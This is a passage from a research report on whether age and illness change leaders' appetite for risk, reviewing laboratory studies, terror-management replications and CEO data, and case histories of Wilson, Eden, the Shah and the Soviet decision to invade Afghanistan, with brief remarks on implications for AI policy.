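| Certain sum or gamble | Chooses between a certain amount and a gamble | −0.03 |
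| Blackjack | Decides whether to take a third card | −0.07 |
| Cambridge Gambling Task | Bets on the colour of the box that hides a token | +0.47 |

Differences in how fast people learn explain most of the contradiction. In the Iowa task, the decks that look attractive at first lose money in the long run, so slow learners appear reckless because they keep drawing from them. In the balloon task, most people start by pumping too little and earn more once they discover that they can safely pump further, so slow learners appear timid because they stop early. Older adults are slower to change their first approach, so they could produce both results even with the same appetite for risk as younger adults.

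The age differences nearly disappear when participants don't have to learn the odds, except in the Cambridge task. In that task, the less likely colour pays more, and Mata and colleagues suggest that older adults may simplify the choice by looking only at the largest prize.

This matters for decisions about new technology because nobody can give a leader the odds in advance. A leader with the same difficulty might stick with his first impression too long. He would be slow to respond to evidence of danger if early demonstrations of an AI system had excited him, or to notice that the system worked if he had distrusted it from the start. Mata and colleagues note, however, that these tasks don't measure the experience people build up over a lifetime. A leader also has advisers who can learn for him, if he listens to them.

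The laboratory evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. More than 90 percent of the studies had too few participants to reliably detect an effect as large as the meta-analysis found for their task. One compared 18 older people with 18 younger ones and reported no significant difference, although its estimated effect was medium-sized. Larger samples give more evidence that older people are more cautious. Dohmen and colleagues found that willingness to gamble real money fell with age in a representative German sample, much as it did in their surveys. *Stability and change in risk-taking propensity across the adult life span* (2016), by Josef and colleagues, found similar age trends in tasks and self-reports, although the two measures were only weakly correlated. Both averages can fall with age even if the people who call themselves bold are not the ones who gamble.

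### Less appetite for risk, or poorer judgement of it?

A person who refuses a good gamble may dislike risk or may have misjudged the gamble. The difference matters for leaders because misjudgment, unlike deliberate caution, may also lead them to take dangerous risks by mistake.

Tymula, Levy and colleagues (2013) studied 135 healthy people. According to the Yale Daily News, adults between 65 and 90 were more risk-averse than younger adults when they chose between possible gains, but more risk-seeking when they chose between losses. They were also less consistent. An inconsistent person might take $60 over a gamble in one round and choose the same gamble over $80 in the next, which no single taste for risk can explain.

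The result for losses is less certain. Levy herself called the study small, as reported in Medical Xpress' *With increased age comes decreased risk-taking in decision-making* (2013). Bownds (2016) quotes the summary of another paper, which found that ageing reduced risk-taking for gains but did not change it for losses. In the 2011 meta-analysis, age made almost no difference to risk-taking for gains or losses. If Tymula and colleagues are right, an old leader who thinks his country is in decline could be more dangerous than his general caution suggests, but the other results give little support for this.

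Inconsistent choices also distort measures of risk preference. Suppose a cautious woman would choose the gamble in 20 of 100 lotteries if she judged each one correctly, but she loses track in 30 of them and picks at random. She would then gamble in 14 of the other 70 and 15 of the random 30, or 29 in total, so she would seem bolder although her taste for risk hadn't changed. The same errors would make a man who normally gambles in 80 lotteries seem more cautious, because he would gamble in only 71.

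*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) analysed 62 results from 30 studies and concluded that people with lower cognitive abilities make more errors but don't prefer more or less risk. In most of the usual tasks, random choices count as risk-seeking, so researchers can mistake errors for a preference for risk. Pachur and colleagues (2017) noted that few studies of ageing had clearly separated the quality of people's decisions from their aversion to risk.

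Judgement can deteriorate without dementia. *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* examined 420 people without dementia who had taken cognitive tests for an average of five and a half years. Those who had declined faster made poorer decisions at the end of that period, even after the researchers accounted for age, education and starting ability. The change in a leader's abilities over time is therefore a better guide to his judgement than his age.

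### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, nearness to death can influence politics without changing a person's appetite for risk. The theory holds that people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to a culture, religion or nation that will outlast them. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend their group and judge its critics more harshly. Rife and colleagues (2025) note in *Registered Replication Report* that the theory's supporters say this partly explains hostility between groups and even war.

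In the standard experiment, one group writes briefly about their own death, which puts them in a state called mortality salience, meaning they have been reminded that they will die. A control group writes about something else unpleasant, such as dental pain. After a short distraction, everyone reads one essay that praises their country and one that criticizes it, then rates the essays and their writers. If the first group prefers the patriotic writer more strongly than the control group does, the researchers conclude that the reminder of death led them to defend their worldview.

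*Mortality Salience, Martyrdom, and Military Might* (Pyszczynski et al., 2006) reports experiments on whether reminders of death change support for political violence. Iranian students in the control group preferred a fellow student who opposed suicide attacks on the United States, but those who had thought about death preferred one who supported them. In a similar experiment in the United States, thinking about death increased support for extreme military action, but only among conservative students. This study comes closest to a leader's choice about war, though the students had no power to order an attack.

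The Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* later tested the underlying effect by repeating a well-known terror management experiment from 1994 with 2,220 participants in 21 laboratories. Klein and colleagues suspected that replications sometimes fail because the people running them lack expertise, so some laboratories followed a procedure developed with the original researchers and others designed their own. The effect did not appear with either approach. The overall estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

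A 2010 meta-analysis had put the average effect at around 0.8. At that size, a person reminded of death would defend their worldview more strongly than someone in the control group about 71 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent at 0.07. Selective publication could account for much of the gap. The Replication Index blog notes that hardly any of the published estimates are below zero. If the true effect were close to zero, many small studies should find negative effects by chance, so the shortage of such results suggests that researchers did not publish them.

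Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who defend the theory, disputed the failure, arguing that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the study's registered plan required. When they excluded those laboratories, they found the effect in the ones that had followed the original researchers' advice. Haaf and colleagues then analysed the data using different rules about which laboratories to include and different starting assumptions about the size of the effect. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*. The defenders' result therefore depends heavily on which laboratories are included.

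Other replications test different steps of the theory. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two experiments on patriotism, with 101 participants in Norway and 784 online in the United States. In 2025, Rife and colleagues did replicate an earlier result, with 3,447 participants in 22 laboratories, showing that researchers can bring thoughts of death to mind and that this works better without a delay before the measurement. This does not establish the claim about war, because a person can think about death without becoming more nationalistic. The finding about delay also fits poorly with the theory, which predicts the strongest effects after a distraction.

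One social psychologist who has argued against the theory for three decades says that his own laboratory has replicated mortality-salience effects more than a dozen times, so the effect may exist under conditions that large replications fail to create. But an effect that disappears when other laboratories follow the instructions is a poor basis for predicting that an ailing president will be more aggressive. The same doubts apply to the 2006 study, which used the same kind of reminder.

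### Death and concern for future people

Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2012), in *It's Only a Matter of Time*, found that reminding people of death made them more generous towards future beneficiaries. People usually care less about others' needs the further away those needs are in time. The researchers attribute the increased generosity to a legacy motive, because helping people who will still be alive after one's death is a way to have a lasting effect.

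The finding supports the idea that a legacy motive can make a leader more cautious. But giving up money for future people is easier to interpret than a decision about risk, because a leader might believe that a conquest or a race to build a powerful technology would also help future people. The experiment also used reminders of death, like those that failed to produce the expected effect in Many Labs 4, so it needs large replications before anyone relies on it.

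### Chief executives

Chief executives are more like heads of state than students are. They control large organizations, take risks with other people's money and often want to leave a legacy. Studies of chief executives' age also measure real decisions rather than questionnaire answers.

Yim (2013), in *The Acquisitiveness of Youth*, found that companies with younger chief executives were more likely to buy other companies. Large acquisitions tend to permanently raise the chief executive's pay, and a permanent raise is worth more to someone with twenty years of work ahead than to someone about to retire. Serfling (2014), in *CEO Age and the Riskiness of Corporate Policies*, found that companies with older chief executives had less volatile share prices, spent less on research and development and were more diversified.

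These results agree with the household surveys about the direction of the effect, but the cause may differ. The pay explanation doesn't involve a change in appetite for risk, and it resembles the career concerns of the Italian mayors. An autocrat of 75 has no comparable pay rise to seek and no retirement date, so he may lack both the young executive's reason to take risks and the older executive's reason to stop taking them.

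Boards also choose executives to suit their companies. A stable manufacturer may hire a man of 62 because it wants little change, while a fast-growing technology company, whose share price would be more volatile whoever ran it, may choose someone of 40. Lower research spending makes a company's profits steadier, but it doesn't always reduce the risk to other people. An executive who saved money by cutting the budget for testing an AI system would increase the danger to everyone else.

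### From households to heads of state

The surveys cover few people as old as the oldest leaders. Dohmen and colleagues left out everyone aged 80 or over, which would exclude Paul Biya, King Salman and, since June 2026, Donald Trump. Some studies sample only students, who are mostly young. *Heterogeneity in Risk-Taking During the COVID-19 Pandemic* mentions one that found only weak and inconsistent effects of age, which its researchers attributed to the sample's narrow age range.

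Selection is a more serious obstacle, because few ordinary people would attempt a political career that might end in prison or disgrace. Suppose that willingness to take risks follows a bell curve at each age, that the average 75-year-old is 0.7 standard deviations less willing than the average 45-year-old, and that only people at least 1.5 standard deviations bolder than the average 45-year-old become leaders. On average, new leaders aged 45 would then be 1.94 standard deviations bolder than the average 45-year-old, and new leaders aged 75 would be 1.85 bolder. The age gap would shrink from 0.7 standard deviations in the population to 0.09 among new leaders, because only unusually bold 75-year-olds would qualify.

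The result is different for a ruler who ages in office. If he took power at 45 with a typical score of 1.94 and his score then fell at the ordinary rate, it would be about 1.24 by 75. He would be less bold than both groups of new leaders, though still much bolder than most people of any age. On these assumptions, long-serving autocrats would become less bold with age, while newly elected old presidents would be almost as bold as young ones. However, nobody has given national leaders the relevant tests, and decades of power might change a person in ways that household surveys cannot detect.

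The stakes also differ, because most of the laboratory tasks involve points or small sums that belong to the participant, while a leader risks other people's lives and may escape the consequences. *Mapping the Ecology of Risk* notes that researchers have rarely tested how well their measures carry over to real-life risky choices, even common ones such as whether to accept a new job. A decision to start a war or release an untested AI system resembles a $100 lottery far less than a decision about a job does.

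Findings about reminders of death are equally hard to apply to leaders. The students who write about dying for a few minutes are usually healthy, but a ruler in his eighties has lost many friends and sees doctors often, so another reminder may have little effect on him. No experiment has reproduced the experience of governing for months after a fatal diagnosis.

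## Medical and biographical records of ill leaders in crises

Several leaders have faced major crises while seriously ill, and their doctors, relatives and colleagues left records. Physicians and political scientists have used these records to argue that illness helped keep the United States out of the League of Nations, led Britain into the Suez crisis and hastened the Iranian revolution. The illnesses are well documented, but their effect on the decisions is much less certain, because historians can usually explain the same decisions without referring to illness.

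### How illness can alter a decision

The political scientist McDermott (2008) argues in *Presidential Leadership, Illness, and Decision Making* that illness changes a leader's attention, time perspective, cognitive capacity, judgement and emotions in predictable ways. A president who can work only three hours a day reads fewer papers and hears fewer objections, so he may accept the first plan his aides bring him. A fatal diagnosis can shorten a leader's time horizon at any age. A stroke can damage judgement directly, while pain and fever may impair it for days and then lift.

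Treatment can also affect judgement. John F. Kennedy took steroids for Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, as well as narcotics and amphetamines. McDermott argues that these drugs influenced how he dealt with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in 1961. Stimulants can make people overconfident and restless, and sedatives can make them slow, so a change in medication might alter a leader's willingness to take risks.

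Secrecy makes a leader's illness more dangerous. According to Medical Xpress (2008), David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, argued that many heads of government receive worse treatment because they and their doctors hide their illnesses. A leader who avoids being seen entering a hospital may go without proper tests and may choose a doctor for discretion over skill. Aides also have to keep visitors away, including those most likely to tell the leader about a mistake.

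### The captive king

*When Illness Strikes the Leader: The Dilemma of the Captive King* (1995), by Jerrold Post and Robert Robins, describes how a sick ruler and his inner circle come to depend on each other. Courtiers owe their positions to the ruler and may lose them, or their lives, under his successor, so they need him in place even when he can no longer do the work. He needs them to hide his weakness from rivals. As he gets sicker, he relies on them for more of his information, and they can increasingly give orders in his name. Neither side can safely end the arrangement, so a country may continue a failing policy because the only man with the authority to reverse it is too ill to do so.

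Post and Robins cite Lenin, who became too infirm to remove Stalin from power. Accounts of Leonid Brezhnev's last years describe a similar dependence on the people around him. Such dependence is probably worst in personalist regimes, where courtiers have the most to lose.

Supporters outside the court have different interests. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) uses selectorate theory, in which supporters back a leader because they expect him to keep rewarding them. A dying ruler cannot promise rewards for long, so news of his illness gives them a reason to look for someone else. This helps explain why a leader's health is, according to an article from the Hoover Institution, the most important state secret in many countries. The article mentions Hugo Chávez, who won re-election in Venezuela in 2012 without being open about his cancer and died five months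 later.

### Woodrow Wilson and the League of Nations

President Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke on 2 October 1919, while the Senate was considering the Treaty of Versailles. His doctor, Cary Grayson, said that the president was paralysed, according to PBS. The treaty would have taken the United States into the League of Nations, which Wilson had helped to design. Many Republican senators would accept it only with reservations that limited American obligations, and Wilson told Democrats to reject that version. On 19 March 1920, the Senate voted 49 to 35 in favour of the treaty with reservations, seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Democrats cast 23 of the votes against it, so Wilson could probably have got the treaty ratified by telling them to accept the compromise.

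McDermott told UC Santa Barbara that Wilson had agreed to compromises over the League before his stroke, and then "suddenly and inexplicably changed his mind". Davidson College's *Health Challenges of Presidents Can Have Outsized Impact on History* (2020) reports that Wilson's doctor thought the stroke had made him more stubborn, inflexible and emotional. His wife, doctor and secretary restricted access to him to hide how ill he was, so few people could tell him he needed to compromise.

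The main rival explanation is Wilson's character. In September 1919, before the stroke, he had set off on a speaking tour to bypass the senators and appeal to the public. His medical history complicates this argument. In 1906, he woke up blind in his left eye, and an ophthalmologist blamed a blood clot and told him to give up active work. Washington Monthly explains that medical historians still disagree about this and other early episodes. If Wilson already had brain damage by 1919, illness might also explain some of the behavior attributed to his character.

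Wilson's stroke is useful as evidence because it happened on a known date. Observers could compare his behaviour before and after it, and his doctor reported a change. But the talks with the Senate were also nearing their end, when any president might have hardened his position. The stroke probably made a compromise less likely, although it did not create the opposition to the League. It also appears to have made Wilson rigid, which is different from making him seek risks.

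### Anthony Eden at Suez

Anthony Eden's illness began with a gall bladder operation on 12 April 1953, when he was foreign secretary. Bile was leaking the next day, according to the surgical review *Iatrogenic Biliary Injury during Cholecystectomy* (2021), and he had repeated infections for years. Eden became prime minister in 1955. In July 1956, President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal, and that autumn Eden went into hospital with a temperature of 106°F (41°C).

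In October 1956, Eden agreed to a secret plan under which Israel would attack Egypt, and Britain and France would then occupy the Suez Canal on the pretext of separating the two armies. British troops landed in early November. The United States threatened economic sanctions, Britain halted the operation, and he resigned in January 1957.

Morris (2006), in *Eden 'was on purple hearts during Suez crisis'*, reported that Owen had found a document by Eden's physician confirming that Eden had been prescribed drinamyl, a mixture of amphetamine and barbiturate. The pharmacologist Malcolm Lader said that people on the drug become disinhibited and act out of character, and larger doses can make them paranoid. Owen concluded that Eden would not have considered the Suez plan if he had been well.

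Eden's biographer Richard Thorpe, who also had access to his medical records, reached a different view. *The shadows of Suez* (Goodhart, 2003) reports that Thorpe found strong evidence that Eden stayed calm during the crisis, did not depend on drugs, and collapsed only after Britain had stopped the expedition. The document Owen found three years later doesn't settle the matter. A prescription shows what a doctor ordered, but it isn't direct evidence of how much Eden took or how it affected him when he made his decisions.

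The support for force among Eden's colleagues is a greater problem for Owen's explanation. Goodhart notes that most of the cabinet shared Eden's belief that Britain's economic survival required Nasser's overthrow by force. Eden's fever also cannot explain why the French and Israeli governments chose war. A French general suggested the plan, and most of the Israeli prime minister's closest advisers were eager to attack. A writer in The Spectator (1958) called it "unfair and ridiculous" to blame Suez on Eden's illness when his ministers were collectively responsible. The thesis *Cabinet Government and the 1956 Suez Crisis* also concludes that cabinet government functioned, despite the secret dealings, and that Conservative members of Parliament would have supported the policy however Eden had reached it. The Gresham College lecture *Leadership and Change* considers the possibility that Eden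 was realistic about Britain's decline and was trying to limit it.

Illness might still explain narrower mistakes. Senior Foreign Office officials, the defence minister and the head of the navy all had doubts, which Eden might have taken more seriously if he had been healthier. After the ceasefire, while Eden recuperated in Jamaica, his ministers organized the withdrawal from Port Said, pressed France to leave Port Fuad and negotiated American support for the pound. The New Statesman (2020) presents this as evidence that a cabinet can keep making decisions during a prime minister's long absence. Eden's colleagues could therefore govern without him, but most of them had agreed with him before the landing.

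### The Shah's concealed cancer

Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, noticed a swelling in his abdomen in April 1974. *The death of an emperor* (Khoshnood and Khoshnood, 2015) reconstructs his treatment, largely from letters by Georges Flandrin, a French blood specialist who saw him 39 times before the Shah left Iran. In May 1974, French doctors diagnosed chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. The Shah's personal physician insisted that they keep this from him, so they told him he had Waldenström's disease, a slow-growing lymphoma whose name avoided the word "cancer". Flandrin said that only seven people, including the Shah, initially knew about the illness. Queen Farah learned of it in 1977.

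Secrecy also disrupted the treatment. The doctors supplied the chemotherapy drug chlorambucil in containers labelled Quinercil, a malaria medicine. The Shah's valet, who did not know this, ordered real Quinercil, and the Shah took it until his doctors found in February 1976 that his spleen had swollen again.

As mass protests spread in Iran in 1978, the Shah wavered between opening politics to the opposition and crushing it. He left the country on 16 January 1979. In *Mental states and political decisions*, the war historian Freedman (2011) suggests that illness made the Shah anxious about his legacy and unwilling to be associated with a civil war, so he held back from using more force. Freedman suggests that it also made him vacillate, which confused his supporters and his allies in Washington and London. Freedman thinks a healthy Shah might have handled the crisis much better, but doubts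 that the Shah had any good options left.

Earlier, illness may have had the opposite effect and made the Shah hurry. On the island of Kish, after feeling his swollen spleen, he said that the island's modernization had to go faster so that he would live to see it finished. In an article for the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy organization, the Khoshnoods argue that he probably rushed to modernize the whole country because he sensed his own mortality. But oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, so he gained the money for faster development at about the same time as he became ill.

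The argument also holds only if the Shah knew his condition was serious. Abbas Safavian, one of his doctors, said that the Shah did not know he had cancer until the late 1970s. Farah Pahlavi told RFE/RL that he was fully aware of his illness, although doctors sometimes avoided the word "cancer". In 1975, the Shah told the French president that he would not be in power much longer, and he later asked his doctors to keep him healthy for two years so that his son could finish his studies and spend a year in Tehran. Khoshnood and Khoshnood conclude that he at least knew he had a serious condition. On that reading, approaching death made him hurry his reforms and prepare his heir, but also made him reluctant to leave a record of bloodshed.

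Foreign governments made plans without reliable information about the Shah's health. In January 1977, the State Department told President Jimmy Carter that the Shah was "in fine health" and had an excellent chance of ruling for another dozen years or more. Several former officials later said that American or French intelligence had known about the cancer by then, so historians still disagree about how well the Shah kept it secret. In an oral history published by the diplomatic association ADST (2016), John Stempel, a political officer at the American embassy in Tehran, recalled speculation about the Shah's health.

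The Iranian revolution had causes other than the Shah's illness. The historian Brew points to falling oil revenues in 1976, followed by inflation and unemployment, and ADST mentions corruption and human rights abuses. The illness helps explain the Shah's indecision once the revolt had begun, but it explains much less about why so many Iranians wanted to remove him.

### Where McDermott and Owen disagree

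McDermott and Owen both think illness changed Kennedy's foreign policy. McDermott concentrates on the Vienna summit, but Owen also attributes the failure of the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in April 1961 to Kennedy's illnesses and badly coordinated drugs, and he credits better treatment for Kennedy's success in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. By then, a specialist had taken over the treatment of his back pain and relied more on exercise and less on drugs.

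Freedman accepts that Kennedy was in pain and performed badly in Vienna, but he sees no need for a medical explanation of either Cuban crisis. Kennedy inherited the Bay of Pigs plan and did not question the Central Intelligence Agency and the military closely enough. He learned from the failure to be more careful with their advice. In both crises, he wanted to avoid escalation without looking weak, which suggests that his aims did not change with his treatment. By October 1962, Kennedy had both a better doctor and more experience, so comparing the two crises cannot separate the effects of medical treatment from those of learning.

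Owen also uses a broader idea of illness that includes his proposed "hubris syndrome", an exaggerated confidence in one's own judgement that develops in people who hold power and usually fades when they lose it. A leader qualifies if he shows at least three of fourteen signs, including at least one of five that Owen and a colleague considered distinctive, such as certainty that history will vindicate him. McDermott looks for the effects of strokes, heart disease, drugs and psychological problems. This difference matters for a study of age because hubris would depend on time in power, while strokes and heart disease become more common in old age.

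Freedman doubts that observers can agree on when confidence becomes excessive. Margaret Thatcher took an enormous gamble in 1982 by sending forces to retake the Falkland Islands. It succeeded, but he thinks people would still be debating her recklessness if it had failed.

### When other leaders think a counterpart is senile

A leader's apparent decline can affect foreign policy even if his mind is sound, because other governments act on their impressions of him. Byun and Carson used declassified American documents to study how officials judged three elderly Asian leaders during the Cold War: Syngman Rhee of South Korea, and Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai of China. They argue that how old a leader seems in meetings, his "perceived agedness", influences whether another government engages with him or bypasses him.

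Meetings can also improve a leader's reputation. The American Spectator's *Now They Say Trump Is Too Old*, a hostile commentary on a later article by Byun and Carson, repeats two of their examples. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, showed at 83 that he was fit and alert during the 1959 Berlin crisis. Zhou, at 73, impressed Henry Kissinger, then the American national security adviser, with his energy and sharpness.

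The documents show what American officials believed about the leaders' condition, and those beliefs may have been wrong. Rhee was a difficult ally who had opposed the armistice in the Korean War, so officials had a reason to dismiss him as senile when he disagreed with them. Bypassing an old leader might strengthen the courtiers whom Post and Robins describe, since foreign governments would deal with them instead. The same could happen in talks about limiting AI development, because each side has to believe that the other leader understands his promise and can make his government keep it.

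### Why the cases prove less than they seem to

Case studies of ill leaders tend to cover crises that ended badly. Suppose that seriously ill leaders handled 60 of 300 crises, and that a quarter of all crises ended badly regardless of the leader's health. Ill leaders would still have handled 15 crises that ended badly, enough for a book of case studies. To show that illness mattered, a researcher would also have to count the other 45 crises under ill leaders and the failures under healthy ones. None of the case studies here includes these counts.

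President Dwight Eisenhower, who forced Britain to stop at Suez, is a counterexample. He had a heart attack in September 1955 and bowel surgery in June 1956, as *Stricken Before Election* describes, but few people attribute his Suez policy to his illnesses, perhaps because it succeeded. In 1981, months after he became president of France, François Mitterrand learned that he had prostate cancer, and he went on to serve for almost 14 years.

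Diagnosing the dead is unreliable. Doctors who never examined the patient must rely on incomplete notes, family memoirs and the recollections of people with reputations to protect. The physician Hugh L'Etang wrote some of the best-known histories of sick statesmen, but Times Higher Education's *Maladies and men at the top* criticized one of his books for relying on second-hand and third-hand sources or on the leaders' personal enemies. A biographer who knows that a leader was ill may also mistake ordinary stubbornness or hesitation for a symptom.

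Better evidence would come from illnesses that began suddenly and for which doctors kept records at the time. A researcher could then compare each leader's decisions before and after the illness began, without first selecting the cases that ended in disaster. Of the three main cases, Wilson's stroke comes closest to meeting these conditions, and the Shah's cancer is the furthest because nobody knows exactly when it began or when he understood it.

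### Rules on incapacity and disclosure

The United States had no clear procedure for replacing a disabled president in 1919. Secretary of State Robert Lansing called cabinet meetings while President Wilson was ill, and Wilson forced him to resign in February 1920. The Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, now provides two procedures. One of them, Section 3, allows a president to temporarily transfer his powers to the vice president by written declaration. George W. Bush did so in 2002 and 2007, and Joe Biden in 2021, each time for a few hours during a medical procedure.

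Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment covers a president who cannot or will not admit that he is unfit. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet, or of another body Congress appoints, can declare him unable to serve, and the vice president takes over immediately. If the president objects and they insist, Congress must decide within 21 days, and he resumes his powers unless two-thirds of each house votes that he is unable to serve. Impeachment requires only a simple majority in the House of Representatives before the trial in the Senate.

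Nobody has ever used Section 4 of the 25th Amendment. The cabinet members who would have to act owe their jobs to the president, and if they failed, he could dismiss them the day he returned. Gradual decline is harder to act on than a coma, because there is no obvious moment when a president who has good and bad days becomes unfit. Parliamentary parties can remove a leader without proving illness, as Thatcher's colleagues did in 1990. Freedman argues that impaired leaders are a much greater problem in repressive autocracies, which lack such checks.

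Section 4 is also too slow for a nuclear crisis. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and he might have only minutes to decide. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check unusual orders from the White House with him. He had no clear legal authority to add that safeguard, and it depended on officers following his instruction instead of the president's.

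No American law requires a president to publish his medical records. Eisenhower's staff announced a "mild" heart attack in 1955, then hid that it had worsened and left a bulge in the wall of his heart. The regular health bulletins Mitterrand had promised concealed his cancer for more than a decade. Owen proposed that independent doctors examine every candidate for president or prime minister, and he expected those with serious health problems to withdraw or disclose them voluntarily. A reviewer of his book *In Sickness and in Power* liked the idea but asked who could guarantee that the doctors would be politically unbiased. An examination before an election would also have missed Wilson's stroke, which came in his seventh year as president.

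The same problem caused a dispute in 2025 over Biden's final years in office. That October, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee published a report accusing his aides of concealing his decline. His physician had refused to answer the committee's questions. Biden had already insisted that he made the decisions himself, and Democrats dismissed the inquiry as partisan. A report written by a former president's opponents after he leaves office is much weaker evidence than an independent examination during his term.

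Most government decisions about AI take weeks or months and pass through several agencies, so colleagues have time to compensate for a sick leader if they are willing to. A sudden emergency, such as an AI system attacking critical infrastructure, would be more like a nuclear alert and leave much less time. The Twenty-fifth Amendment does not cover the heads of private AI companies, so their boards would have to notice the illness and act.

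## The Soviet decision to invade Afghanistan in 1979

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan on 25 December 1979. Two days later, special forces stormed a palace in Kabul, killed President Hafizullah Amin and replaced him with Babrak Karmal, a rival from the same communist party. The war lasted nine years. Most observers think the war created or worsened the strains that broke up the Soviet Union, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents.

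Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had turned 73 a few days before the invasion and had been seriously ill for years. Most of the men who decided with him were around 70 or older. *Why the USSR Sent Troops into Kabul in December 1979*, a master's paper, lists an ageing and increasingly paranoid leadership among the causes. The documents allow a better test of this idea than is possible in the cases of Wilson, Eden and the Shah, because the same men had considered sending troops in March 1979 and refused.

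### The refusal in March

In mid-March 1979, much of the army garrison in Herat, in western Afghanistan, joined an uprising against the communist government of Nur Muhammad Taraki. Taraki asked for Soviet troops. The Politburo, the committee of party leaders that ruled the Soviet Union, met three days in a row. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of CPSU CC Politburo Discussions on Afghanistan* (1979) records who argued what.

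Brezhnev was ill on the first day, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *Afghanistan*, and a senior party secretary, Andrei Kirilenko, chaired the meeting. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, insisted that the Soviet Union could not lose Afghanistan under any circumstances. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, agreed, although he expected the world to call the Soviet Union an aggressor. The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had two plans ready, one of which would have flown in an airborne division within a day. Kirilenko asked whom the troops would fight and worried that it would be ordinary Afghans, but he said later that the meeting had leaned towards sending some forces.

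The premier, Alexei Kosygin, then telephoned Taraki, who let slip that almost nobody supported his government. He wanted Soviet Tajiks in Afghan uniforms to drive the tanks. The next day, Andropov reversed his position. He argued that a poor, religious and mostly illiterate country was not ready for socialism, and that the Soviet Union could keep the government in power only with "the aid of our bayonets".

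Gromyko listed the drawbacks of sending troops. The army would have to shoot at Afghans. The Soviet Union would lose its improved relations with the West, including the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons and a planned meeting between Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter. China would benefit, and the non-aligned countries would turn against Moscow. The United Nations Charter allowed a state to ask for help against an outside attack, but he considered this an internal conflict. In return, the Soviet Union would gain a backward country with little influence. Kosygin saw no advantages at all, and Ustinov also opposed sending troops.

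Brezhnev joined on the third day and approved what his colleagues had already decided. He complained that the Afghan army was falling apart "and we are supposed to wage the war for them". Kosygin told Taraki that Soviet troops would make things worse because they would have to fight some of his own people, according to openDemocracy's *Russians in Afghanistan part I*.

Afghan forces retook Herat without Soviet ground troops. In *Lenin's Brain*, Gregory describes an eleven-page report that again firmly opposed using ground troops. The Politburo accepted its recommendations on 12 April. Gromyko, Andropov, Ustinov and Boris Ponomarev, who ran the party's international department, signed the report. Three of the four directed the invasion eight months later.

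### From Taraki's murder to Andropov's letter

Brezhnev received Taraki in Moscow on 10 September and promised him support. Within days, Taraki's deputy, Amin, overthrew him, and Amin's men killed him on 8 October, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The Kremlin physician Yevgeny Chazov wrote in his memoirs that Brezhnev reacted vigorously despite his reduced mental sharpness. Brezhnev called Amin "scum" and asked whether other countries would still believe his assurances of protection.

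The fullest account of what followed is Lyakhovskiy's *Inside the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan and the Seizure of Kabul* (2007). Lyakhovskiy, a military historian who served on the General Staff in 1979, considers Brezhnev's remark about his word the most important passage in Chazov's memoir, and concludes that personal feelings counted for more than any objective need to invade. Chazov doubted that Brezhnev's comments had triggered the invasion, though he noted that preparations began after the murder.

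On 29 October, before Moscow turned to force, Gromyko, Andropov, Ustinov and Ponomarev advised the party leadership to keep working with Amin, hide its distrust of him and limit arms deliveries. They said they would propose other measures if he began to turn against the Soviet Union.

Soviet leaders were losing contact with people who knew Afghanistan. The ambassador, Alexander Puzanov, had spent more than seven years there, but none of them asked for his opinion when he came home in November. General Ivan Pavlovsky reported after two months in the country that the Afghan army could become strong enough to deal with the rebels, and Ustinov stopped calling him. A deputy interior minister then flew to Kabul and warned that the opposition would take power any day. According to Lyakhovskiy, officials had an unwritten rule to report mainly what suited their leaders.

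In early December, Andropov sent Brezhnev a handwritten letter. Historians know it only from notes that Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later made for a conference. Andropov (1979), in *Personal memorandum Andropov to Brezhnev*, warned that Amin had wrecked the Afghan party and army through mass repression. Amin had also reportedly been in secret contact with an American agent and promised tribal leaders a policy of neutrality. Karmal and another exile had a plan to replace Amin and had asked for Soviet help, possibly including military help. Andropov thought the two Soviet battalions already in Kabul were enough, but advised keeping a larger force near the border in case of trouble.

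Andropov was therefore proposing a coup with troops in reserve, not yet a large invasion. Ustinov reportedly told him, "You're quite the adventurist, Yura."

### The December meetings

On 6 December, the Politburo agreed to send a detachment of about 500 soldiers in uniforms that would not identify them as Soviet. Amin had asked for troops to guard his residence, so he welcomed the detachment, which later helped to overthrow him. The KGB secretly flew Karmal to Bagram air base the next day.

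Brezhnev met Andropov, Gromyko, Ustinov and the party's chief ideologist, Mikhail Suslov, in his office on 8 December. Lyakhovskiy lists arguments that Andropov and Ustinov could have used, including that American missiles placed in Afghanistan might threaten the Soviet space-launch centre at Baikonur and that Afghan uranium might help Pakistan or Iran build a bomb. The group decided to prepare two options. The KGB would try to remove Amin with its own resources, and the army would go in if that failed.

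On 10 December, Ustinov told the chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, to prepare 75,000 to 80,000 troops. Ogarkov called the plan reckless and said a force of that size could not stabilize the country. Kosygin phoned Ogarkov the next day, learned that he opposed the plan and asked him to change Ustinov's mind. Ogarkov tried, and Ustinov shouted at him. Ogarkov also told Brezhnev and the inner circle that the Afghans had always resisted foreigners and that an invasion would turn "all of eastern Islam" against the Soviet Union. Andropov replied that Ogarkov was there to write down instructions, not to give his opinion. Brezhnev then said they should support Andropov.

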